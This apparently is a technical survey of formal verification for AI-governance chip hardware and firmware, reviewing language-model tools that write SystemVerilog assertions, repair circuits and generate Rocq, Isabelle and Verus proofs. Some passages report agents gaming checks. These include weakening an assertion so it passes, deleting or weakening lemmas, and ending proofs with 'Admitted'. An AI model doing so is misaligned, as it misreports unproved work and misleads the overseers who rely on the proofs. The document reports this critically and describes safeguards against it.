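**Bounded search** looks for a violation within a fixed number of cycles. Write I(s) for "s is a reset state", T(s, s′) for "s′ can follow s", and P(s) for "s obeys the rule". The solver then looks for states s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>k</sub> that satisfy:

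I(s<sub>0</sub>) ∧ T(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ T(s<sub>k−1</sub>, s<sub>k</sub>) ∧ ¬P(s<sub>k</sub>)

If bounded model checking finds no violation in runs of up to k cycles, the rule holds for the first k cycles after reset, but a later violation is still possible. For example, suppose a circuit block fails to stop after the last operation its licence allows. If every licence grants at least 1,000 operations and the block performs at most one per cycle, a search of 100 cycles can't reach the bug.

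**Induction** removes that limit. The tool checks that every reset state obeys the rule, and that every state obeying the rule leads only to states that also obey it. If both checks pass, the rule holds forever. The second check causes difficulty because it includes states that the circuit never reaches.

For example, a block might keep two copies of its counter, C and D, as a safeguard, and stop when D is zero. In the real circuit the copies are always equal, so the block never computes when C is zero. But the tool also checks an impossible state where C = 1 and D = 5. After one operation, C is 0, D is 4 and the block is still running, so the induction fails even though the circuit is correct. An engineer has to add a helper rule, C = D, and prove it too.

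Both methods run out of time on large designs, because more registers mean more states and more helper rules, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially. When the solver reaches its time limit, the tool reports "undetermined", meaning it has neither proved the rule nor found a bug. Engineers therefore usually check one block at a time and write down assumptions about its surroundings. If they assume that nobody can write to the counter through the debug port, but the finished chip allows it, the proof does not apply to that chip.

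### Two rules for the licence block

Engineers usually write such rules as SystemVerilog assertions, in the same language as much of the world's RTL. For the licence block, let `count` be the number of operations left, and let `op_start` be 1 in every cycle in which an operation begins. The signals `sig_ok` and `nonce_ok` are 1 when the block holds a licence with a valid signature and the current random number. Two of its security rules then look like this:

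```systemverilog
no_compute_at_zero: assert property (
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n)
  (count == 0) |-> !op_start );

no_free_credit: assert property (
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n)
  !(sig_ok && nonce_ok) |=> (count <= $past(count)) );
```

The second line of each assertion makes the tool check the rule at every clock tick except during a reset. The third line has a condition to the left of the arrow and a requirement to the right. With `|->` the requirement applies in the same tick as the condition, and with `|=>` it applies in the next one.

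The first assertion means that no operation may begin while the counter is zero. The second means that the counter must not be higher in the next cycle unless the block holds a properly signed licence with a fresh number. This second assertion would catch the wrap-around bug described earlier, because a counter that jumps from zero to its largest value has gone up without a licence.

The second assertion doesn't check whether `sig_ok` and `nonce_ok` are themselves correct, though. If firmware checks the signature, as in the design described earlier, the model checker examines only what the circuit does with the firmware's result. A circuit that failed to discard used random numbers would also pass. Catching that error takes a third rule, `(sig_ok && nonce_ok) |=> !nonce_ok`, which requires a number to stop being current as soon as the block has accepted it.

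This notation is hard to review for anyone who doesn't use it daily. *SpecAlign* (2026) uses a language model to split an assertion into its parts and restate it in plain English, so that assertions can be compared by meaning. The same method could help a regulator who knows what the rules should be but can't read SystemVerilog.

### Assertions that pass for the wrong reason

An assertion can pass because its condition never occurs. Engineers call this vacuous. Here is an example for the licence block:

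```systemverilog
(count < 0) |-> !op_start
```

The counter holds an unsigned number, which is never below zero, so the assertion passes on every circuit, even one with no stop switch. Writing `disable iff (rst_n)` instead of `disable iff (!rst_n)` would be just as bad, because it turns the check off whenever the chip is running.

The usual protection is a cover property, which makes the tool look for a reachable state in which the assertion's condition holds. If no such state exists, the assertion is vacuous. But a cover property doesn't detect useless assertions whose conditions do occur. For example, the condition in `(count == 0) |-> (count <= 1)` occurs often, but the assertion checks nothing because 0 is always less than 1.

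### From documents and code to assertions

Language models can write assertions from the specification, the RTL, or both, and Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off. A specification defines what the circuit should do, but it rarely gives the exact signal names and clock cycles that an assertion needs. The RTL supplies these, but it may contain a bug, and a model that reads it may write an assertion that treats the bug as correct behaviour.

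Even copying the code's logic correctly takes some care. Consider two lines of RTL:

```systemverilog
if (count == 0)   run <= 0;
else if (request) run <= 1;
```

The second line takes effect only when there is a request and the counter is not zero. If a model writes `request |=> run`, it omits the first branch, and its assertion would require computation even when the counter is zero. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) identifies this as an error that models can make. It also warns that a correct benchmark answer may change when someone rewrites the RTL without altering what it does.

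*STELLAR* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) tries to reduce such errors by showing the model similar examples. The system splits a design into small blocks and computes a fingerprint of each block's structure, such as how its branches nest and which clock edge it uses, ignoring signal names. It then shows the model the three or five closest matches from a library of about 10,000 pairs of RTL and assertions. It also counts the paths through the new block and tells the model to write exactly one assertion for each.

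They tested three small models on about 5,000 other blocks. With five examples, the share of assertions with valid syntax rose from 84.9% to 99.8% for GPT-4o mini, from 46.3% to 84.4% for CodeLlama-7b and from 33.3% to 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8b. With GPT-4o mini, the share of blocks in which every path had an assertion rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Rajabi and colleagues also tried three complete designs: two communication controllers and a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function. They measured coverage using the cone of influence, which is all the logic that could affect the signals in an assertion. Coverage rose from 67.0% to 85.7% on the first controller, from 37.7% to 81.3% on the second, and from 49.5% to 78.3% on SHA-3.

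None of these tests measured whether the assertions find bugs, and there is reason to doubt that they would find many. STELLAR uses only the RTL and requests one assertion per path through it. If the code wrongly starts an operation when the counter is zero, the assertion that most accurately describes that path will require this behavior. Such assertions are more useful for catching mistakes introduced later, when someone changes a correct design.

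### How tool feedback corrects a draft

A first draft often fails to compile or contradicts the circuit. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents ProofLoop, an agent that uses a model checker to correct its drafts. The agent first gathers information for up to six rounds, searching the RTL for relevant code and querying JasperGold, a commercial model checker from Cadence, for facts such as which signals affect a register and how that register resets.

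The agent then writes its assertions, and JasperGold tries to prove them. If JasperGold returns an error or a counterexample, the agent edits the assertion and tries again, for up to three rounds. Assertions that JasperGold proves, or can't decide in time, are also checked for vacuity. In one example, the agent wrote an invalid expression for a range of registers. After JasperGold rejected it, the agent listed the registers one by one, and JasperGold proved all five assertions in the next round.

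Mashnoor and colleagues ran ProofLoop on 192 designs from a benchmark called FVEval, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B. ProofLoop scored 82.0% on functional correctness, which they define as the proportion of assertions that JasperGold proved, compared with 43.2% for plain prompting. The agent was much better at using feedback to fix syntax than meaning. It corrected 59.3% of its syntax failures, but fully recovered in only 20 of the 101 cases in which JasperGold had disproved an assertion.

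That score rewards agreement with the circuit, which is a problem if the circuit is wrong. A counterexample can mean that either the assertion or the design is faulty, but ProofLoop always edits the assertion. Suppose it wrote the `no_free_credit` rule for a licence block with the wrap-around bug. JasperGold would return a counterexample starting at zero, and the agent could get its proof by adding an exception for zero, which would remove the one check that had found the bug. In security work, someone should see each counterexample before an agent changes the rule that produced it.

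### Do the assertions catch bugs?

*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how earlier benchmarks test assertion writing. Several, including FVEval and the dataset behind STELLAR's library, use "golden" RTL, which is a finished, correct design. The task then amounts to translating correct code into assertions, but engineers write assertions because they don't yet know whether the code is correct.

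AssertLLM2 therefore uses the correct RTL only for marking. It covers 83 open-source designs, from simple controllers to processors, with an average of 2,888 lines of code. For each design, a language model and human experts turned the original documents into a clean, structured specification. Wu and colleagues also made 20 faulty versions of each design, changing one detail in each, such as swapping two connections or deleting a branch. They used a tool to confirm that each change altered the circuit's behaviour.

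In the main test, six models wrote assertions from the specification alone. JasperGold discarded any it could not prove on the correct design and ran the rest on the faulty versions. A bug counted as caught if at least one assertion failed. The table gives averages for one run and the result of merging three runs.

| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved on the correct design | Bugs caught, one run | Bugs caught, three runs merged |
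|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 13 of 22 | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 77.9% | 8 of 18 | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 89.2% | 5 of 13 | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The best model wrote valid code 95% of the time, but no model caught more than 12% of the bugs in one run. (The article's text mentions a peak in the high 20s after merging, but the highest figure in its results is 18.5%.) The coverage figures suggest that this is because many assertions touched important signals without constraining them much. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the assertions' cone of influence covered 66% of the design, but the proofs needed only 23% of it.

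Even 12% is generous in one respect, because the evaluation used a correct version of each design to remove wrong assertions before counting. A team with a new chip has no such version. Of the 38 valid assertions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for a typical design, JasperGold failed to prove 17 even on the correct version. In practice, an engineer would have to work out which of those failures pointed to real bugs.

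In other respects the test put the models at a disadvantage, because they couldn't revise assertions that JasperGold rejected. All six also date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model in a loop like ProofLoop's would probably do better, though perhaps not on every kind of rule. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a specialised system whose syntax scores were close to those of strong general models, but whose assertions had the right meaning more often, by an average of 22.7 percentage points on the three harder levels of its test. Better syntax scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's assertions have also improved in meaning.

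Wu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty RTL together with the specification on 12 of the designs. This helped on some, such as a small cipher, where the model could detect that the code and the specification disagreed. It made the results substantially worse on two larger designs, where they think the model sometimes followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

### Starting from a catalogue of weaknesses

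Security rules pose an extra difficulty because most designs have no written security specification to start from. Tan and Sturton (2026), in *CHARGE*, started instead from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of typical flaws. They reduced each entry to three parts: a target to protect, an action on it, and the condition under which the action must or must not happen. For the licence block, one triple would be (operation counter, increase, valid signature and fresh number).

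Given one catalogue entry and one RTL module, CHARGE works in three steps:

1. A language model finds the signals that match the triple. It begins with the broad categories above the chosen entry in the catalogue, so that it can pick out a sensitive register even if the code that should protect it is missing.
2. The model lists the expected behaviour in English, with instructions to use the RTL only for context.
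3. The model fills in an assertion template that Tan and Sturton wrote by hand for that entry, and adds a cover property to detect vacuity.

The triples and templates fall between English and SystemVerilog, but they aren't a complete formal language because the second step is ordinary prose. Zheng and colleagues describe other systems with intermediate stages, such as AssertCoder, which first converts tables and timing diagrams into pseudocode or formal expressions. Such stages make each step easier to inspect, but if one stage drops a detail, later stages can't recover it.

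Tan and Sturton tested CHARGE on 42 known bugs in three chip designs from a hardware hacking contest. With GPT-4.1, it produced assertions that caught 27. The benefit of the structure was clearest on the 14 bugs in the 2021 design. When Tan and Sturton simply asked the models for assertions about the right catalogue entry, GPT-4.1 caught one bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught three and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught six. With CHARGE, each model caught 11.

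On that design, 92.2% of GPT-4.1's assertions were not vacuous. One of them revealed a bug missing from the contest's list, in which an encryption key survived a reset and the circuit could keep using it. CHARGE also exposed errors in three assertions that people had written for these designs. In two, the writers had confused `|->` with `|=>`, and the third had a wrong address range.

The 64% detection rate may overstate how well CHARGE would work on a new chip. CHARGE received the matching catalogue entry and the right module for each bug, whereas a team with a new chip would have to try many combinations of entries and modules and sort through the results. The models' training data may also have included the original contest designs. CHARGE also did worse on long modules. Modules where it missed bugs averaged 872 lines, compared with 355 for those where it caught them.

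Tan and Sturton suspect that the faulty code misled the model in three of the 15 misses, despite the instructions. In one case, the RTL lacked a transition between two states, and the model wrote an assertion that ruled the transition out. CHARGE excludes 46 of the catalogue's 110 hardware weaknesses, including side channels and physical attacks, because an ordinary assertion can't express them.

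All four studies used Cadence's commercial checker, and none used a chip maker's private designs. Rajabi and colleagues argue that companies would benefit most from a system like theirs, because company archives contain years of RTL with expert-written assertions. That is plausible, but their test used a public dataset of short, synthetic examples. The choice of checker may also matter for governance, because a rival government would want to repeat the proofs with a tool it trusts. Tan and Sturton note that open-source tools can also check their assertions.

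### Thirty-one requests to an NVIDIA accelerator

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied AI to a circuit similar to those that governance would target. It used an automated system of language-model agents to examine the "CSB master" in NVIDIA's Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source design for running neural networks. This module reads the address in each configuration request and forwards the request to the right part of the accelerator.

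The agents listed what the module should protect and chose a matching weakness from the CWE catalogue, access control that is too coarse. They noticed that a request's 50 bits contain two control bits, a 16-bit address and 32 bits of data, but nothing that identifies the sender or the sender's privileges. The module also never refuses a request, because its "ready" signal is fixed at 1.

The agents then wrote a test plan and the simulation code for 31 requests: four writes to units that access memory, one read, a scan of 18 addresses, and eight writes in quick succession. In the simulation, 30 of the requests (29 writes and one read) reached their destinations, and the simulation flagged all 30 as security violations. The remaining request was for an unused address. The module accepted it too, but sent it to an internal dummy unit that the test did not monitor.

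Hasan and colleagues tested the module on its own, so their finding does not establish a flaw in any product. In a complete chip, another circuit may stop untrusted requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues say that whether their finding is a vulnerability depends on how a chip maker connects the module and who can reach it. To show a real flaw, someone would have to demonstrate a path from untrusted software to the module in a complete chip.

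The simulation also added little to what the code had already shown. The module has no privilege check and receives no information about privileges, so it was almost certain to forward the requests. More usefully, the agents raised the question of who is responsible for this check. If a licence counter sat behind a port like this one, any program that could reach the port might be able to refill it.

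Hasan and colleagues suggest three fixes: filter requests before they reach the module, add the sender's identity to each request, or accept a request only after an authorisation check. If each request included the sender's identity, an engineer could write an assertion that only authorised requests go through, and a model checker could test it for every possible request instead of 31.

### Repairing faulty circuits

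After a tool finds a bug, someone has to fix it without breaking anything else. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 417 real bugs from the history of six open-source hardware projects. For each bug, an agent received a bug report and the project's complete code, and had up to six hours to fix it. The benchmark then checked the agent's fix with a simulation test that fails on the original code and passes with the developers' own fix.

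The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, fixed 295 of the 417 bugs (70.7%). On the two roots of trust that Mjolnir scanned, it fixed 15 of 16 bugs in Caliptra but 157 of 245 (64.1%) in OpenTitan, which supplied more than half of all the bugs. Model fees for GPT-5.4 were about $1.81 per bug. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed nearly as many bugs (68.1%) for about $0.51 each.

Cui and colleagues describe three common kinds of failure. Agents often edited the module where the symptom appeared when the cause was elsewhere. In one small processor, for instance, they changed the controller that wrongly reported an illegal instruction, but the error came from the stage that fetches instructions. Some found the right place but misunderstood the timing, and updated only one side of an exchange between two modules. Others repaired the circuit correctly but did not update the files that have to match it,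 such as OpenTitan's descriptions of its registers.

The models have improved since, so 70.7% probably understates what agents can do now. However, all the fixes came from public projects, and some may have been in the models' training data. A simulation test also can't show that a repair is secure. Only 62% of the files GPT-5.4 edited were part of the original developers' fix, compared with 93% for Claude Opus. The extra edits were mostly related to the bug, but every additional change needs review close to tape-out.

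A model checker gives stronger evidence than a simulation. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (Das, Jha and colleagues, 2026) combined GPT-5.5 with the model checker JasperGold on six modules of an open-source RISC-V processor. Each module had 24 to 76 assertions that held on the correct design. A language model inserted a bug, such as an inverted condition, and GPT-5.5 tried to repair it from the code alone. If any assertion still failed, GPT-5.5 was shown the failing assertions and tried again.

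GPT-5.5 repaired 28 of 59 single-line bugs at the first attempt and another 30 when given the failing assertions, leaving one unrepaired. In a harder test, Das and colleagues put eight bugs at once into each of two modules, and GPT-5.5 fixed 15 of the 16. Checking is fast for blocks of this size, with JasperGold taking between about 0.1 and 1.3 seconds per module.

These bugs were artificial, and GPT-5.5 only had to search a block of 200–300 lines known to contain the bug. More importantly, a repair counted as correct if all the assertions passed. The assertions covered roughly 90–98% of each module, and a repair could still be wrong in ways they didn't check. For example, a repair that stopped the circuit from computing at all would pass both licence-block assertions above.

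Das and colleagues had also hoped to test OpenTitan with assertions written by two published AI systems. Most of these assertions failed or passed without any clear pattern, so they dropped that design. For now, this kind of repair works best on circuits that already have good assertions, and a new governance mechanism would start without any.

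## Can AI prove that governance firmware is correct?

Model checking works well for small circuits. Firmware is harder to check because it loops over messages of varying length and shares memory with other programs, so an automatic search of its states usually runs out of time. Engineers can instead write a mathematical proof about the program and have a computer check every step. Few projects have done this because such proofs have taken experts years to write.

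Language models can now write many of these proofs. In 2026, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 of its target lemmas (intermediate results) in a library for reasoning about concurrent programs. However, none of the AI studies described below covered root-of-trust firmware, and people still had to decide what to prove.

### Why an unreliable author is acceptable

A proof assistant is a program, such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in Rocq. The user states a theorem, which becomes the goal, and then enters commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces a goal with simpler ones, or with none if it solves the goal.

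In a Rocq proof of the theorem "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", one tactic assumes P and Q, another splits the goal into Q and P, and two more prove those goals from the assumptions. As the tactics run, Rocq builds a full record of the argument, called the proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks it.

The tactics can be complicated or even faulty, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A language model that chooses the tactics may guess or cite a lemma that doesn't exist, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof. By contrast, an expert has to judge a bug report from Mjolnir, and Caliptra's maintainers often disagreed in their judgements.

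This is especially useful between rivals. A government that distrusts the chip maker, the AI model and the company behind the model could check the same proof by running the kernel on its own computers.

It would still have to trust the kernel, the statement of the theorem, and the mathematical description of the programming language and the processor. It would also have to trust the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, if the proof is about source code and nobody has verified the compiler.

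An AI agent that can edit files might also make a proof file pass the check without proving the original lemma. It might delete a difficult lemma, weaken its statement, or end the proof with `Admitted`, a command that makes Rocq accept a statement without proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by the compiler researcher Zoe Paraskevopoulou, reports that models sometimes silently weaken theorems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) addresses this by running its agent inside a program that blocks such commands and confirms that every target lemma is still present and unchanged.

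### A theorem for the licence block

The licence block's firmware should ensure that the chip never performs more operations than the issuer has granted. Let U be the number of operations performed so far, and let G be the total number granted by all accepted licences, counting each licence once. The theorem is that U ≤ G at all times. U and G exist only for the proof, so the chip doesn't need to store them.

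U ≤ G is too weak to prove by itself. If U equals G and the chip performs one more operation, the claim becomes false, and nothing in it rules that step out. The proof needs a stronger statement that also mentions the counter C, and that every step of the program preserves. Such a statement is an invariant. This one works:

C + U ≤ G, and no accepted licence contains the current random number.

The proof checks the starting state and then each thing that can happen:

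- **Start.** C, U and G are all 0, and the block has accepted no licences.
- **Request.** The firmware generates a new random number. C, U and G stay the same.
- **Licence.** The block accepts a valid licence for N operations. Its random number is new, so the licence is new too, and C and G both rise by N. The firmware then discards the number.
- **Operation.** The block allows this only if C is above 0. C falls by 1 and U rises by 1, so their sum stays the same.
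- **Power failure.** C returns to 0 and the firmware discards the current random number. C + U can only fall or stay the same.

The invariant therefore always holds. Since C is never negative, U ≤ C + U ≤ G, which proves the theorem. Model checkers use the same induction, but here a person or an AI supplies the invariant, and the proof works for a counter of any size.

Several of the flaws described earlier would prevent this proof. If the firmware did not discard a used random number, the second half of the invariant would fail immediately after the block accepted a licence. If the counter restarted from a value the owner had saved in external memory, C could rise while G stayed the same.

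The proof can also expose cases the rules don't cover. If C + N is too large for a 64-bit counter, C wraps round to a smaller number and the owner loses credit. The invariant above allows this, but if an engineer had written C + U = G instead, the proof would fail and the engineer would have to decide what the block should do when the counter overflows.

So far this is a proof about rules, and the chip runs code. For each function in the firmware, someone has to prove a statement of this form:

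{C + U ≤ G} `accept_licence(message)` {C + U ≤ G}

This statement, called a Hoare triple, means that if the condition on the left holds before the function runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards. Proofs of real systems contain thousands of similar statements. The proof must also show that the function writes only where it should in memory, because an overlong message could overwrite C.

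Large projects usually split this work into layers. The top layer is an abstract description like the five steps above, and the bottom layer is the code. Engineers prove that each lower layer does only what the layer above it permits. This is called refinement.

The theorem also assumes that nobody can forge the issuer's signature, random numbers never repeat, the circuits count correctly, and the processor executes every instruction as its manual describes. An attacker who briefly lowers the voltage at the right moment breaks the last assumption, so the proof no longer applies.

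### What such proofs cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code meets its specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of C, while Tu and colleagues give 22 person-years. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

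At that rate, 1,000 lines of firmware would take two person-years. Proving the 72,000 lines that Mjolnir scanned would take more than 140.

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested in the 2010s whether this effort made systems harder to hack. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter, and used seL4 to separate its parts. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

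HACMS proved only part of the helicopter's software correct, and governance firmware may not need a complete proof either. If a verified kernel isolates the licence code from everything else, a bug elsewhere is less likely to reach the counter, and engineers can concentrate on proving a few thousand lines correct.

### Small models on seL4's theorems

Researchers use the public seL4 proofs to test AI. They delete a human-written proof, keep the theorem, and ask a model to prove it.

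In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AutoReal, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, to prove theorems about seL4. They trained it on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with an explanation in English. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) from all ten categories of seL4 proof. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of up to 256 attempts. With five attempts, the rate was 37%.

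The theorems AutoReal proved seem to have been fairly easy. Its 341 successful proofs contain 670 steps in total, or about two each. It proved 13 of 46 theorems connecting the C code to its specification, the category closest to firmware verification.

For each theorem, Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. In a comparison on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this material and 24 without it. An engineer proving something new would have to find the right lemmas first.

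He and colleagues also trained small models on seL4, but had them propose one proof step at a time. Isabelle applies each proposed step, other tools discard goals that have a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising remaining goals. If the search gets stuck, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

This system proved 77.6% of its test theorems, but mostly ones with short proofs, so the human proofs of those theorems made up only 36.2% of the lines in the test set. On theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines, it succeeded about 20% of the time.

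He and colleagues also estimate that the system saves 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs. They tested this without engineers, by giving the system the first part of each human proof and recording how much of the proof it needed to finish the rest. The calculation gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof, and 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems the system had already proved without help. The 36.2% is a better guide to how much proof writing the system could replace.

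### Proofs for Rust code

Many newer systems, including Caliptra's firmware, use the programming language Rust. Verus is a tool for proving properties of Rust code. A developer writes what must be true before and after each function runs, and Verus turns this into logical formulas for an automatic solver. When the solver can't finish a proof by itself, the developer adds intermediate claims or points to useful lemmas. Verus has no small kernel like Rocq's, so its users have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas.

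The system in *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes these additions with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model from 2025. KVerus first collects the definitions a function depends on, even if they are several files away. It then searches for useful lemmas by meaning, using English descriptions the model wrote beforehand. If Verus rejects the result, KVerus sends the model the error message and relevant parts of the Verus manual, up to ten times.

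Liu and colleagues tested KVerus on three Rust projects after removing the existing proofs, and counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. KVerus solved 183 of 359 tasks (51.0%), while its underlying model solved 16 when given only the target file and error messages.

| Project | Tasks | Solved by KVerus |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics library | 104 | 81 (78%) |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 50 (56%) |
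| CortenMM, memory management for an operating system | 166 | 52 (31%) |

CortenMM is the hardest of the three and the most similar to firmware. A typical task there involves 193 lines of specification and nearly 14 lemmas. When Liu and colleagues switched off KVerus's search for lemmas, it solved only seven of the 166 tasks.

KVerus also generated 1,387 lines of proof for 23 CortenMM functions and lemmas that nobody had yet verified, and the developers reviewed the proofs and accepted them into the project. Only two of the 23 were ordinary executable code, and their proofs totaled 36 lines. The others concerned the mathematics of the memory tree or an abstract model of how processors lock parts of it.

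Experts still did some of the work. They repaired faulty specifications, a problem the next section covers, and tidied the proofs. In one case, an expert replaced more than 100 generated lines with 34.

### What stronger models can do

Kan and colleagues' system, Aria, gives one lemma at a time to Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant. Aria has no special strategy for finding proofs. The agent reads the surrounding files and writes a proof, and Rocq checks it. If a step fails, Aria returns the line number, the error and the open goal, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times.

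The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for proving the correctness of programs that run at the same time and share memory. Such proofs matter for firmware like Caliptra's, where other parts of the chip can change mailbox data after a command has checked it. Proving an Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days.

Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules. Aria then proved all of them, 79% on the first attempt, with no human intervention once the run started. The run took about 380 hours (16 days). The slowest lemma took 4.7 hours, and one lemma needed 28 retries.

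Aria also proved all 217 lemmas selected from RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe, including locks that prevent two programs from changing the same data at once.

Kan and colleagues also tried an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. Given 40 Iris lemmas with short proofs, it proved them all, as Claude did, but took about seven times as long. On proofs longer than about 50 lines, it often failed even after 30 retries, while Claude reliably wrote proofs of more than 200 lines.

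Aria had a great advantage, though, because Iris already contained the definitions and the statement of every lemma, in an order where each lemma builds on earlier ones. For new firmware, somebody has to find that structure. In the licence block, the hard part was thinking of C + U ≤ G, and the five checks afterwards were easy.

A compiler project gives some evidence that AI can do part of this too. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. This stage names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), then compute f(a)". The theorem is that if a program finishes with a result, the transformed program gives a matching result.

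Claude planned the argument, wrote the helper lemmas, ran Rocq and corrected its errors, sometimes for hours without supervision. The finished proof had about 7,800 lines (the article's introduction gives about 6,000) and took about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou wrote no Rocq proofs herself. She chose which part to tackle next, explained the reasoning in English when Claude got stuck, and reviewed the result.

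She had previously tried this proof by hand and set it aside. A 5,300-line proof about a closely related stage had taken experts several months. The comparison is less impressive because those experts had to invent the technique, while Claude could use their proof as a template. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which reports on a similar project, describes the compiler proof as mainly an adaptation that still required new reasoning.

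Claude noticed that the template's technique for programs that run forever does not carry over to the new stage, and proved this with a counterexample. Paraskevopoulou later extended the proof to cover these programs with AI help, but writes that this involved "frustration and limitations".

In another project, she gave a model a 45-page handwritten proof about a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Over a weekend, the model turned the language's definitions and the proof into about 4,400 lines of Rocq and found a small, fixable error in the original. For governance firmware, this suggests that engineers could work out the main argument on paper and leave much of the formal version to an AI. They would have to check the definitions carefully, because Rocq's kernel can't check whether a definition describes the real chip.

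### Could the models have remembered the proofs?

Most of the tests above reuse theorems whose proofs are public, so the models' training data may have included those proofs. The table summarises this risk and people's role in the tests.

| Test | Who stated the theorems | What people contributed | Was a proof already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, seL4 | seL4's developers | The definitions and lemmas used in the human proofs | Yes |
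| He and colleagues, seL4 | seL4's developers | No help with individual proofs in the main test | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, 23 new CortenMM targets | The project's engineers | Corrected specifications, review and tidying | No |
| Kan and colleagues, Iris | Iris's authors | Nothing after launch | Yes |
| Paraskevopoulou, compiler stage | Adapted from the older proof | Guidance in English and review | Only for a related stage |

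Both seL4 studies kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but each started from a general model that may have been trained on seL4's public files. Kan and colleagues blocked their agent's access to the web and to old versions of the files, which prevents copying during the test but not recall from training.

All three groups point out that most of the generated proofs differ from the human ones (94% for AutoReal). This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could remember the key idea and express it differently.

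Kan and colleagues therefore also tested 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated from Rocq to Lean. Aria proved them all, 90% on the first attempt. They argue that the model could not have learned these proofs, since no Lean versions existed. But the corresponding Rocq proofs were public, so Aria may only have had to translate them.

The new CortenMM proofs and the compiler proof are stronger evidence, because nobody had published proofs of these results before. They cover far fewer theorems than the Iris test, and people helped with both. Still, together with the Iris results, they make it hard to explain the models' success by memory alone.

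### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The similarity between AutoReal's 51.67% and KVerus's 51.0% is a coincidence. AutoReal is a small model that proved Isabelle theorems with up to 256 attempts and a list of the relevant lemmas. KVerus used a much larger model on Rust code, with three runs, and had to find the lemmas itself. Even the two seL4 studies can't be compared directly, because they used different sets of theorems.

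Results can depend as much on the task as on the system. In tests by Tu and colleagues, their agent AutoRocq proved 48.0% of lemmas from mathematics but 30.9% of those from program verification. KVerus's results varied more, from 78% on the mathematics library to 31% on CortenMM.

Aria's 100% doesn't show that Iris is easier than seL4 either. Opus 4.7 is a much stronger model than the small ones tested on seL4, and none of these studies tried it on the seL4 theorems. A library about regular languages (sets of strings that simple machines can recognise) offers a better comparison. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of its lemmas, while Aria proved all 318. It's unclear how much of that large improvement came from the newer model and how much from Aria's design.

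The percentage of theorems an AI proves is also the wrong measure for a finished chip. If an AI proves 99 of the 100 lemmas behind the licence theorem, the theorem is still unproved, and the missing lemma may be false because of a bug. For a security claim, the useful result is a complete proof for one piece of firmware, with a record of how long it took and how much people helped.

### What is already proved in chip firmware

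NVIDIA began using formal proof in its firmware before the current AI tools existed. It writes some of the security firmware for its chips in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. SPARK's tools work much like Verus, by passing logical formulas to automatic solvers. People mostly use them to show that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing outside an array or exceeding the range of a number.

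For the licence block, a proof of this kind would rule out the overlong message that overwrites nearby memory. It would not catch firmware that fails to discard a random number, because that code runs without error. To rule out that bug, engineers would have to write the requirement to discard the number into the program as a contract and prove that the code meets it. "Written in SPARK" can therefore mean anything from basic memory safety to a full proof of the licence theorem, so a regulator would need to see which properties the engineers proved.

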